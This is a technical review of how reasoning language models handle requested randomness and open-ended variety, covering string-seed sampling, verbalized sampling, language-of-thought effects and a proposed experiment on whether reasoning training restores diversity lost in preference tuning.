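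In one summary of its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly worked out that each digit should have a one-in-ten chance, then just picked 7. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro imagined a random number generator that returned 3, but its final answer was 8. This kind of reasoning restates the problem without adding any randomness to the choice.

The bias can make a system easier to attack. Gu and colleagues had Gemini models choose one of four servers to inspect, and told them to pick each equally often so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. With even choices, an attack on any server would succeed 75% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one of the same two servers in 99.7% of calls, so an attack on the least-inspected server would succeed 99.9% of the time.

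Direct comparisons of thinking on and off are scarce. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B gave 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100, so thinking reduced this model's bias without removing it, but one model is weak evidence. Parikh found the opposite tendency for one-word answers, which became more conventional when models thought first. The two results are compatible. Parikh didn't ask for randomness, so the models had no reason to look for an unusual answer, while a request for a random number at least gives a model a goal to reason about.

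Gu and colleagues also compared base and reasoning models with thinking off, by reading the probability of each digit. The distance from an even spread was about 0.12 for the Qwen3-8B base model and 0.77 for the finished model. For Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, it was 0.11 for the base model and 0.65 for Think. So the training that turned these base models into reasoning models did not leave them with even preferences among digits. These measurements don't show which stage of training made the preferences uneven, and Olmo's Think model was not meant to answer without reasoning.

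Reasoning models do much better when the randomness comes from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for a choice among ten digits. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters divided the interval into ten equal parts, found the part that contained the number, and passed the statistical test. Models could also carry out the steps of a pseudo-random number generator in their reasoning. Such a generator is a fixed formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. Given the code and a seed, Qwen3-8B computed the correct digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, but Qwen3-1.7B only 21.3%.

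The models no longer succeeded when they had to choose their own seeds, because they kept choosing the same few. Their answers also repeated when they ran real code. The Python was correct, but the environment apparently started from the same seed every time. The repetition stopped when the prompt told the model to use the current time as the seed.

Showing the model its earlier answers helped with even distributions but introduced patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided digits close to the one it had just given. When it wrote a long list in one call, the same values sometimes repeated every ten numbers.

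### Making a seed out of text

A model that can't pick a random number can still write a fairly unpredictable string of characters. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) introduced a method based on this idea. The prompt tells the model to write a random string and then use it to make the choice, without specifying how. The models mostly added up the numerical codes of the characters and took a remainder.

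For example, the characters in the string K7mP9xQ2 have the ASCII codes 75, 55, 109, 80, 57, 120, 81 and 50, which add up to 627. To simulate a fair coin, the model divides 627 by 2 and gets a remainder of 1, which could stand for tails. For a coin that should give heads 30% of the time, it divides 627 by 10 and gets a remainder of 7. If remainders 0 to 2 mean heads and 3 to 9 mean tails, the result is tails again.

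The string need not be very random. Suppose that each character has an odd code with probability $q$, independently of the others. For one character, the probability of an even result minus that of an odd one is $1-2q$. Each further character multiplies this gap by $1-2q$, so after $n$ characters

$$P(\text{odd sum})=\frac{1-(1-2q)^n}{2}$$

If 70% of characters have odd codes, one character gives an odd result 70% of the time. With two characters the figure is 42%, with four it is 48.7%, and with eight it is 49.97%. Even if 90% of characters have odd codes, sixteen of them bring the figure to 48.6%. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for larger numbers of options. With $M$ options, where $M$ is prime, and a distance $d_i$ between the remainder of character $i$ and an even spread, the distance for the sum is at most

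$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n}2d_i$$

The bound shrinks with every character whose $d_i$ is below one half, which explains why a string can succeed where a single number fails. Picking 42 is one heavily biased choice, while the sum depends on every character in the string, each of which is only mildly biased. The randomness still comes from the software that samples the tokens, so at a temperature of 0, separate calls would return the same string and the same answer.

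The argument can fail if the characters depend on each other. A model that wrote a random half-string and then repeated it would always get an even sum, however random the first half was. The argument also fails if whole strings recur. If half of all calls produced one particular string that led to heads, heads would come up about 75% of the time, and making the string longer would not help. A repeated beginning does not matter when the model sums the whole string, as long as the rest varies, because it only adds a constant. But it ruins the result if the model uses only the first character, as QwQ-32B did in one of Misaki and Akiba's tests.

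They compared the method with a plain request on five tasks, with 100 separate calls per task and ten repetitions. The table shows two DeepSeek models, the assistant V3-0324 and a later version of the reasoning model R1, alongside a real random number generator. The scores are Jensen–Shannon divergences multiplied by 1,000. Like total variation distance, this measure is 0 for identical distributions.

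| Target probabilities | V3, plain | R1, plain | V3, string | R1, string | Generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin, 50–50 | 6.0 | 36.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Coin, 30–70 | 111.5 | 69.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, even | 136.0 | 106.3 | 15.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 10–20–70 | 117.3 | 49.5 | 15.7 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Nine words, one at 36%, eight at 8% | 297.3 | 138.2 | 44.9 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

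With a plain request, R1 beat V3 on four of the five tasks, even though it ran at a lower temperature. R1 still did poorly. On the 30–70 coin, its score was roughly what a model would get by giving heads about 4% of the time. On the fair coin, its score matches a split of about 76 to 24, which is worse than V3's. Other reasoning models varied widely. On the nine-word task, QwQ-32B was nearly as far off as V3, at 260.6, while OpenAI's o4-mini was much closer, at 61.6. Comparing V3 with R1 also can't separate the effect of R1's training from the effect of thinking before it answers.

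The string helped both kinds of model. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, improved from 113.1 to 9.8 on the uneven version of rock-paper-scissors. Jang and colleagues argue that step-by-step prompting can't fix the failure because the model's internal random number is biased. That holds for procedures that start from a single number, but GPT-4o avoided the problem with a better procedure, using a string. This skill therefore doesn't require reasoning training, though such training probably makes the arithmetic more reliable. With the string, R1 came close to the generator on every task, while V3 did so only on the coins. Models below about 8 billion parameters often couldn't carry out the procedure correctly.

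Longer thinking also helped. Misaki and Akiba varied the limit on how many tokens s1.1-32B, another reasoning model, could use to think before giving an integer from 0 to 127. Its answers became more evenly distributed as the limit rose from 512 to 30,000 tokens. This is good evidence that a chain of thought can supply randomness, but the experiment used the same trained model throughout, so it doesn't show what the training contributed.

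### Comparing two strings

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested how random the strings are by asking each of six models for 1,000 strings of 16 characters. None used the 95 available characters evenly, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of them. In another test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with K7mP9xQ2, the example above. Repeated beginnings do more damage when the target is a continuous range, because a model that reads the string as a long decimal gets almost the same number each time.

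Their remedy is to have the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them position by position. The model writes 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. If both characters come from the same distribution, however biased, each is equally likely to be the higher one. Ties count as 0, so

$$P(1)=\frac{1-P(\text{tie})}{2}$$

If a model used only 29 characters, all equally often, an average of one comparison in 29 would be a tie, and the model would write 1 about 48.3% of the time. The model reads the sixteen bits as a binary number and divides it by $2^{16}$ to get a value between 0 and 1, which it then converts to a sample from the distribution the user wants.

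Guo and colleagues tested this method with five models and five continuous distributions, and it came closest to the target in 24 of the 25 combinations. The comparison with the single-string method is a little unfair, as they acknowledge, because Misaki and Akiba designed that method for choosing among listed options. The symmetry argument also requires the two strings to be independent, but a model writes the second with the first in its context. If it wrote the same pair and shuffled them the same way in every call, it would always return the same number.

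### Randomness on request and variety without it

Jang and colleagues asked three base models to pick among five options with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The models' distances from this target were between 0.30 and 0.36, while a model that ignored the percentages and chose evenly would score 0.30. The base models' answers were varied but showed little sign of following the instruction. R1 with a string follows such instructions almost perfectly, even though its answers cluster heavily without one.

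The skill carries over to open-ended requests if the prompt asks for it. Misaki and Akiba ran R1 on NoveltyBench's 100 hand-written prompts, with eight answers to each. R1 gave an average of 4.70 distinct answers when the prompt asked for diverse output, and 6.19 when the prompt also asked it to generate a random string. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 instead gave 5.57 distinct answers, but a slightly higher combined score for quality and variety (6.03 against 5.92). On prompts from real conversations, the string raised the number of distinct answers from 3.39 to 5.25. For creative prompts, R1 often wrote a template and used different parts of the string to fill in the details.

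Whether a reasoning model chooses at random depends on the request. RLVR doesn't reward a spread of answers, so it doesn't specifically train a model to write itself a random string when a user wants a joke. *Sample What You Say* (2026) aims to train models directly to close the gap between stated and actual probabilities, but that would still be training to follow a stated distribution. A user who types "tell me a joke" doesn't state one, so a model that can simulate a fair coin perfectly may still tell that user the same joke every time.

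## Does thinking first make open-ended answers more varied?

When a prompt asks for a single idea or word, turning on a reasoning model's chain of thought has mostly made its answers more alike. When the prompt asks for as many different answers as possible, thinking has helped some models give more varied ones. Few studies have tested either case, and most can't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

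### What switching thinking off can show

Switching one model's thinking on and off tests only the effect of the thinking. Testers have to compare the model before and after reasoning training to find out what the training changed.

The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose (the figures are invented) that before reasoning training, an assistant gives five different answers in ten tries. After training, it gives three with thinking off and four with thinking on. Someone who had only the trained model would see thinking raise the count from three to four and might conclude that reasoning training restores variety, even though the training lowered the count from five to four.

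Other studies compare a thinking model with a separately trained assistant, which mixes the two effects.

### Research ideas

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) ran the largest comparison of ideas generated with thinking on and off, in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They collected 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably led to it. Each model under test then read the titles and abstracts of those studies and proposed one new idea.

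GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the human and machine ideas into seven types of motivation, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or two literatures that nobody has connected, and into seven types of method. On 150 papers, its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers. Chen and colleagues divided the entropy of each distribution by its maximum, so a score of 1 means an even spread over the seven types. They ran two models with and without thinking first.

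| | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, off | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on | Human papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of motivations | 0.658 | 0.481 | 0.683 | 0.620 | 0.926 |
| Entropy of methods | 0.734 | 0.649 | 0.845 | 0.823 | 0.920 |
| Distance from human motivations | 0.382 | 0.590 | 0.400 | 0.470 | – |
| Ideas that connect separate work | 49.7% | 71.1% | 52.2% | 59.1% | 12.1% |

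With seven types, an entropy of 0.658 corresponds to $7^{0.658}$, or about 3.6 equally common motivations. Thinking reduced this number from 3.6 to 2.5 for Qwen and from 3.8 to 3.3 for DeepSeek. The human papers had 6.1.

The distance in the third row is total variation distance, and nearly all of it comes from the models proposing to connect separate work more often than the human papers did. With thinking on, Qwen proposed this 59 percentage points more often, which accounts for its whole distance of 0.590. Overuse of this type of idea also accounts for DeepSeek's distance, with thinking on or off. Thinking increased the overuse in both models.

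Qwen's individual ideas got slightly better with thinking on. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 11.0% of them as superficial combinations of earlier work, compared with 20.6% with thinking off. Someone who read only one idea might therefore think that the chain of thought had helped, and could not tell that the whole collection had narrowed.

A chain of thought could narrow the results just by letting the model choose among drafts. Suppose half of a model's first ideas are of the connecting type. If the model drafts two ideas and keeps a connecting one whenever it has one, the share rises to $1-0.5^2$, or 75%. With three drafts, it rises to 87.5%. This only illustrates how considering more options can make choices less varied if the model judges the options by the same criteria every time.

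Each model gave only one idea per set of papers, so the entropy measures variety across prompts, not among ideas from the same papers. The prompt's instruction to look for gaps *across* the papers also encourages connecting ideas, and a model that thinks first may follow it more closely. Chen and colleagues tried other wordings and still found the preference. The human papers come from thousands of research teams, so their spread is a demanding standard for one model, though this doesn't affect the comparison between thinking on and off.

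The one-word answers in Parikh's study also became more conventional with thinking turned on. Olmo 3's stories became slightly more varied when Karouzos and colleagues suppressed its reasoning, but the variety of its answers on most other tasks hardly changed.

### When the task is to find many answers

The results are more favourable to thinking on CREATE, a benchmark by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026). Each of its 931 questions asks for different ways to connect two things, such as the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and members of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. An answer is a list of paths. One path might go from Abdul-Jabbar to UCLA, where he studied, and then to the mathematician Terence Tao, who works there and belongs to the academy.

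A path counts only if a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, accepts every link as true. Its quality, from 1 to 5, depends on its least specific link. A link that at most ten people or things could share earns a 5, and one that 5,000 or more could share earns a 1. Attending the same large university is therefore a weak connection. The score for a whole list, called creative utility, is

$$s=\sum_{i}\gamma^{\,i-1} f(u_i)\,\min_{j<i} d(u_i,u_j)$$

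Here $f(u_i)$ is the quality of path $i$, and $d$ is its distance from an earlier path, based on embeddings and scaled from 0 to 1. The first path has a distance of 1. The patience $\gamma$ determines how much later paths count, and a program orders the paths greedily for a high total. Suppose the patience is 0.9 and a list has paths of quality 4, 3 and 3. The second path is completely different from the first, but the third resembles one of them, with a distance of 0.24. The list scores $4 + 2.7 + 0.58$, or about 7.3. Unlike NoveltyBench's utility score, this score isn't divided by the total weight, so a longer list of good paths scores higher.

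| Model | Thinks first | Tokens | True paths | Mean distance | Creative utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | No | 863 | 2.3 | 0.50 | 4.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think | Yes | 10,334 | 2.3 | 0.44 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | No | 1,938 | 5.1 | 0.53 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 3,225 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 1,076 | 6.0 | 0.65 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | Yes | 1,910 | 4.9 | 0.51 | 7.0 |
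| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | Yes | 6,351 | 7.9 | 0.53 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Yes | 23,370 | 15.3 | 0.51 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 12,063 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 13.4 |

The best evidence here that thinking can increase variety comes from GPT-5-mini. When its reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the number of true paths tripled while the average distance between them stayed about the same, so the longer lists covered a wider range.

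Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the model, because gpt-oss-120b gained nothing from higher effort. But that model produced only 5% more tokens at high effort than at low effort, so the comparison barely tested longer thinking. Doubling the token limit for Olmo and Qwen also hardly changed the length of their output.

Comparisons between thinking and non-thinking models gave mixed results. Olmo's thinking model scored higher than its assistant, mainly because its best connections were more specific, even though its paths were more alike than the assistant's. Qwen's thinking model scored lower than a Qwen assistant of similar size because it found fewer than half as many true paths. The models in each pair also differ in their training.

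Separate attempts used tokens more efficiently than a long chain of thought. When Wadhwa and colleagues pooled several independent answers from GPT-4.1, the score rose from 9.4 to 16.0, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 13.4, with about a quarter as many tokens. In the reasoning traces they read, models often returned to the same people and places, so some of the thinking added nothing new.

The judge probably undervalues unusual connections. When one of the researchers checked 346 links by web search, nearly half of those the judge had rejected were true, and many of its errors involved obscure people and things. The overall score correlated moderately (0.55) with two researchers' ratings of creativity. CREATE also measures variety within one list, from a model told to be varied. It doesn't test whether the model would give the next user the same list.

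### Why thinking helps writing so little

A chain of thought greatly improves a model's mathematics but barely changes how well it writes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, tested Qwen3-8B with thinking off and on. Thinking raised its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20.9 to 67.3. Its scores on two writing tests barely rose, from 71.2 to 71.8 on WritingBench and from 71.9 to 72.2 on HelloBench. They found similar gaps in two other comparisons, but those were between separately trained models.

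To see why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the kinds of thinking in the models' traces. On mathematics, the models often checked their answers and went back when something was wrong, which helped them reach correct results. On writing tasks, they mostly planned what the piece should contain and then wrote it, with hardly any checking or backtracking.

This suggests a reason why thinking might not make stories more varied either. A model that never reassesses its first plan is unlikely to change it. If it plans a story about the same lighthouse keeper every time, a longer plan will only describe that character in more detail.

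Liu and colleagues trained models to revise their drafts. A writer model produced a draft, and a judge model criticised it using a list of criteria. The writer then rewrote the criticism as its own reflections ("Wait, I found that...") and revised the draft. The researchers kept only revisions that raised the judge's score and fine-tuned Qwen3 on 3,000 of these examples. They then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 writing requests. One part of the reward came from comparing the finished text with a good reference text. The other part rewarded a reflection only if the model identified a real problem in it, proposed a suitable fix and made that fix in the final text.

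Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 80.7 after fine-tuning and to 83.8 after reinforcement learning. Much of the gain didn't require the new style of thinking. Fine-tuning on the finished texts without the thoughts raised the score to 76.7, and fine-tuning on a larger Qwen model's ordinary reasoning raised it to 78.8.

WritingBench scores each text by itself, so scores can rise even if the texts become more alike. About 70% of the useful revisions on that test improved general qualities such as clarity, coherence and depth. The others corrected errors or brought the text closer to the request. Revising every draft to meet one judge's criteria might even make the drafts more alike, just as choosing among research ideas by one taste would. Rewarding revisions that abandon a common plot might make the drafts more varied, but these experiments did not include such a reward.

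### Thinking in another language

The content of the chain of thought can affect how varied the answers are, even when they are all in English. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, made four reasoning models think in 15 languages by starting the chain with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking". Before the final answer, they inserted a sentence saying that the answer would be in English only.

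Each model answered each of NoveltyBench's 100 hand-written prompts 15 times at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives the number of distinct answers out of 15, calculated from the percentages that Xu and Zhang report. The last column uses each of the 15 languages once.

| Model | Thinking in English | One other language (average) | Mixed languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
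| Qwen3-14B | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.8 |

The effect was smaller on 100 Infinity-Chat queries. Qwen3-8B gave 3.1 distinct answers with English thinking, 3.4 with another language, and 4.2 with mixed languages. Thinking in a single other language made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B. Quality ratings from GPT-4o mini fell by only one or two points out of 100 on average.

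With mixed languages, some of the variety comes from the software changing the language between calls, much as it comes from the role numbers in *Forty Shades of Blue*. The result for single languages is more surprising, because the answers still vary more when the model gets the same instructions every time. Qwen3-8B gave 6.2 distinct answers when thinking in Hebrew. Xu and Zhang found that languages generally gave more variety the further their internal representations were from those of English, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88.

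They did not establish why, but two explanations could each be partly right. Post-training may have narrowed the models most in the languages it used most. Chinese fits this explanation, since Qwen comes from a Chinese company and thinking in Chinese barely increased Qwen3-8B's variety. The models may also be less competent in the other languages and make more mistakes. Thinking in Hebrew raised the distilled DeepSeek model's count from 5.7 to 7.4, but lowered its quality score from 95.8 to 89.2.

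Mixed languages also made the models' answers to multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey more varied. On a scale from 0 to 100, the entropy of Qwen3-8B's answers was 40 with English thinking, 53 when the prompt asked for novel responses and 59 with mixed languages. For Qwen3-32B, however, asking for novel responses gave higher entropy on these questions than mixed languages did (53.4 against 50.4), contrary to Xu and Zhang's statement that their method consistently did best.

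The results of this study show that differences between chains of thought can lead to different final answers. Ordinary English chains may produce similar answers partly because the chains themselves are similar. Every model in the study thought before answering, so the results don't show whether thinking adds variety compared with answering directly.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

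*Verbalized Sampling* changes the request instead of the chain of thought. A user who would normally type "Tell me a joke about coffee" asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. Software can then pick one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

In the paper's example, the ordinary request produced the same joke five times, about a coffee that got mugged. The new request produced five different jokes with stated probabilities of 0.18, 0.12, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07. The probabilities add up to 0.62, so drawing jokes in proportion to them would give the first joke 29% of the time. The effective number of jokes would be 4.8, even if the model returned the same list in every call.

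The reason it works is that the most likely *list* can be varied even when the most likely *answer* is a cliché. If $x'$ is the new prompt, $L$ is a list and $w_L(a)$ is the probability of drawing answer $a$ from that list, then

$$P(a)=\sum_L P(L\mid x')\,w_L(a)$$

A model can put nearly all of its probability on one list and still give varied answers, because the random draw from that list happens outside the model. This avoids the weakness that Jang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, which could describe a distribution accurately but couldn't sample from it. But if the model always returns the same list of five jokes, users will only ever see those five.

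For poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as the ordinary request. Human ratings rose by 25.7%, and the paper reports that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models tended to benefit more. The tests covered ordinary assistants such as GPT-4.1 as well as two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

The stated probabilities may matter less than the list. The experiments compared equal numbers of answers, some from separate calls and some from lists of about five. A model that writes a list can see its earlier items and avoid repeating them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers in one list. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage on a set of simple questions was 92.8% with the plain list and 87.2% with probabilities.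 For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Probabilities helped Llama more when the instructions were in the system prompt, raising its coverage from 83.0% to 89.3%.

On CREATE, where the ordinary prompt already asks for a long list, asking models to state a probability for each path lowered their scores. GPT-4.1's score fell from 9.4 to 6.3, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 8.5 to 7.5. Both models found fewer true paths, and GPT-4.1 found only half as many. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that stating the probabilities makes the task more complicated.

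### Can a prompt undo a loss that lies in the weights?

Verbalized Sampling may seem to contradict evidence that changing how a trained model answers doesn't restore its diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed Olmo 3's reasoning, most of the lost diversity did not return. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a training method for more varied sampling, cites their study for the view that the loss can lie in the training data and learned weights, not only in the sampling settings.

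But switching thinking off is different from asking for a distribution. With thinking off, the model still has to give one answer to the same question, and its weights still favour the same answer. Asking for five jokes with probabilities is a different question, and the same weights favour a varied list in response. So the weights can cause the narrowing and still contain the other jokes. NoveltyBench showed this too, since models became about as varied as a group of people when they could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one.

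A new prompt can only recover answers that the model would still include in a list. It doesn't help a user who types "tell me a joke" and reads the first reply, unless the application rewrites the request and draws from the list for them. The method works on GPT-4.1, which answers without a chain of thought, so the variety it recovers doesn't depend on thinking first.

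## What experiment would show whether reasoning training restores diversity?

A decisive experiment would take one preference-tuned model whose base model is public, continue training several copies of it in different ways, and measure how much of the lost variety each copy regains. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are suggestions unless they come from a named study.

### The starting checkpoint and its four branches

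The experiment must start from a model that has lost diversity, and that loss should not already reflect reasoning training. Olmo 3's Think and Instruct lines are poor choices because both learned from examples written by the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B looks more suitable. It is an ordinary assistant, its base model is available, and post-training roughly halved its effective number of one-word answers in Parikh's census.

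Tülu normally answers directly, so the prompt would turn thinking on by telling it to reason between two markers before answering, and off by telling it to answer at once. Training should use both prompts in every branch, with the reasoning prompt for perhaps four fifths of the problems. Otherwise answering at once would be unfamiliar to the trained models, as it was to Olmo's Think model.

The branches train on the same mathematics problems in the same order, with 16 answers per problem and the same number of steps. They differ only in the reward and the KL penalty.

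| Branch | Reward | KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain RLVR | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one | None |
| RLVR with a KL penalty | Same as plain RLVR | Towards the starting checkpoint |
| Random rewards | As many 1s as plain RLVR gave on that problem, dealt out at random | None |
| RLVR with a diversity reward | 1 to 2 for a correct answer, more if few of the other correct answers use its method; 0 for a wrong one | None |

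Further training might loosen the effects of preference tuning, whatever it rewards. The random-rewards branch measures this effect. It gets the same amount of reward as plain RLVR, but its rewards don't depend on whether answers are correct, so the difference between the two branches is the effect of rewarding correct answers.

But random rewards can themselves change a model's entropy. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coin flip as the reward. Entropy fell steadily when they used GRPO's usual clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and rose when they turned clipping off. For a model with only two possible answers and no clipping, they calculate that random rewards lower entropy on average if the likelier answer has less than 82.4% of the probability, and raise it if that answer has more. A tuned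 model's most likely answer often has more than that, so an unclipped control could regain diversity for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Both branches must therefore use the same clipping.

Random rewards can also improve accuracy. In one run without clipping, a Llama model trained on R1's solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on a mathematics test within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150. Therefore, only plain RLVR's advantage over the random-rewards branch should count as learning from correct answers.

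The diversity branch tests whether a reward for varied mathematics also makes stories more varied. If it doesn't, a sceptic could say the tests can't detect a recovery. A short extra run that directly rewards variety on open-ended prompts would answer this objection, and there is good reason to expect it to work. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on real chatbot requests. Its score for distinct answers on NoveltyBench fell from 2.95 to 2.31 with a reward for quality alone, but rose to 4.26 with their DARLING method, which also rewards diversity. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the score fell from 5.28 to 2.08 with quality alone and rose to 5.49 with DARLING, so the method mostly preserved that model's variety rather than adding to it. However, the classifier that supplied the diversity reward was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, so the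 extra run should use one measure as the reward and a different one as the test.

Each branch needs several training runs with different random seeds, because chance alone can make one method or answer take over. Six is a reasonable minimum. If the correctness signal had no effect, the same branch would come out ahead in all six pairs of plain RLVR and random-rewards runs only 3.1% of the time ($2\times(1/2)^6$). With five pairs, the figure is 6.3%. Four branches with six seeds each make 24 runs.

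The training also has to make the model better at mathematics, which it hardly did for Olmo's RL-Zero models. If plain RLVR doesn't raise accuracy on new problems by at least ten percentage points, the run should continue longer before anyone interprets its diversity scores.

### The recovery ratio

Let $D_{\text{base}}$ be the base model's diversity on some measure, $D_{\text{pref}}$ that of the preference-tuned starting checkpoint, and $D_{\text{after}}$ that of a finished branch. The recovery ratio is

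$$R=\frac{D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{pref}}}{D_{\text{base}}-D_{\text{pref}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the branch restored nothing, and 1 means that it is as varied as the base model. A negative ratio means a further loss. With a base diversity of 0.32, a preference-tuned diversity of 0.10 and a final diversity of 0.12,

$$R=\frac{0.12-0.10}{0.32-0.10}=\frac{0.02}{0.22}\approx 9\%$$

These are the rounded averages for the Think line in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Without rounding, the ratio is 6%, so rounding made the recovery look 50% larger than it was.

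The ratio becomes unstable when the base model and the tuned model have almost the same diversity. In the example, where the gap is 0.22, an error of 0.01 in the final diversity changes the ratio by less than 5 percentage points. If the gap were 0.03, the same error would change it by 33 points. Testers should always report the raw difference too, and should leave out the ratio for any task where the confidence interval for the original loss of diversity comes close to zero.

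For the same reason, they should average the diversities across prompts before dividing. Suppose one prompt lost 0.40 and regained 0.04, while another lost 0.01 and regained 0.02. The first regained 10% of its loss and the second 200%, for an average of 105%. Together, the two prompts lost 0.41 and regained 0.06, which is about 15%.

The measured recovery also depends on the scale. If the effective number of answers falls from 9.1 to 2.2 and then rises to 3.0, the recovery is 12%. Measured in entropy, the logarithm of that number, the recovery is 22%. Testers need to pick one scale before they see the results.

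The base model's diversity score also depends on its prompt. In Fortier and colleagues' test, a cheerful opening phrase alone made the base model's metaphors alike. A tuned model would appear to have lost much less diversity if the baseline prompt included that phrase. No single prompt format is correct, so the experiment should test the base model with at least two and report the ratio for each.

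### Four groups of tasks

The experiment needs separate tasks for variety that the model produces without being asked, randomising on request, and creative work. Problems with checkable answers form a fourth group because reasoning training acts on them directly.

| Task group | Prompts and answers | Answers that count | Main measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unprompted one-word choices | 96 prompts, 100 answers each | Real members of the category | Entropy |
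| Requested random numbers | 5 requests, 1,000 answers each | In the requested range and format | Total variation distance from the target |
| Writing and ideas | 200 prompts, 32 answers each | Good enough for a reader to accept | Distinct ideas among 8 acceptable answers |
| Checkable problems | 300 problems, 64 answers each | Correct according to a program | Distinct methods among 8 correct answers, and pass@k |

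Sampling should use a temperature of 1 without top-p truncation, then be repeated at common chatbot settings. Truncation probably matters little for numbers. Ansari found that, at a temperature of 1, top-p sampling at 0.95 typically added only 0.035 to the total variation distance.

For one-word choices, the experiment could reuse Parikh's 96 prompts, but draw 100 answers per prompt from each checkpoint instead of 20. Entropy might rise because the model favours new answers, not because old ones return, so the experiment should also track specific answers. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) did this for 15 random-choice tasks. For each task, they took the base model distribution that most resembled that of the model after SFT, marked the answers that made up 90% of it, and tracked the probability of those answers through the later stages.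 To test whether lost answers return, the experiment could list the answers that the base model gives at least 1% of the time and the preference-tuned model gives less than 0.1% of the time, then measure how much probability they have after RLVR.

The experiment should also repeat some prompts in other wordings but score each wording separately. Samanta and colleagues introduced each task in 100 ways, such as with a playful drum roll or a formal calculation. The base models' favourite numbers changed a lot from one introduction to another, while the SFT models' favourites hardly changed. Pooling answers to several wordings would therefore make the base model look more varied than any one user would find it.

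The tester could ask for a random number from 1 to 10, from 1 to 30 and from 1 to 100, a die roll, and a flip of a coin that should land heads 70% of the time. With thinking off, the tester can calculate the probabilities exactly by Ansari's method, which needs at most 200 short computations for the range up to 100. Ansari's rule of excluding any model that has less than a 10% chance of replying with just a valid number is worth keeping. With thinking on, the tester has to sample the model's answers and compare them with those of a real random number generator, as *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of sampling from requested distributions, does. The sample size can greatly change the result. Every model passes that benchmark's statistical test with a single draw, because one number almost never looks suspicious, but Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's pass rate falls to 7% at the largest sample size.

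For the uneven coin, the experiment should measure each model's distance from the requested 70–30 split instead of the recovery ratio. The base model is a poor standard here because its answers are varied but depend little on the stated percentages.

The writing and ideas group could combine NoveltyBench's 100 hand-written prompts with an equal number of story prompts and requests for research or product ideas. Readers decide whether they would accept each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and a judge model can take over once it agrees with them on a few hundred cases. The standard must be the same for every model. The base model will often fall short, so it may need several hundred attempts to produce eight acceptable stories. Comparing exactly eight from each model keeps the sample sizes equal.

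For problems with checkable answers, comparing eight correct answers per model again keeps the comparison fair, but problems that at least one branch can barely solve will drop out, leaving pass@k as the only measure for them. The problems should be newer than the models. In the Olmo study, six of the 15 test sets overlapped with the training data by 7% to 30%.

### Human answers

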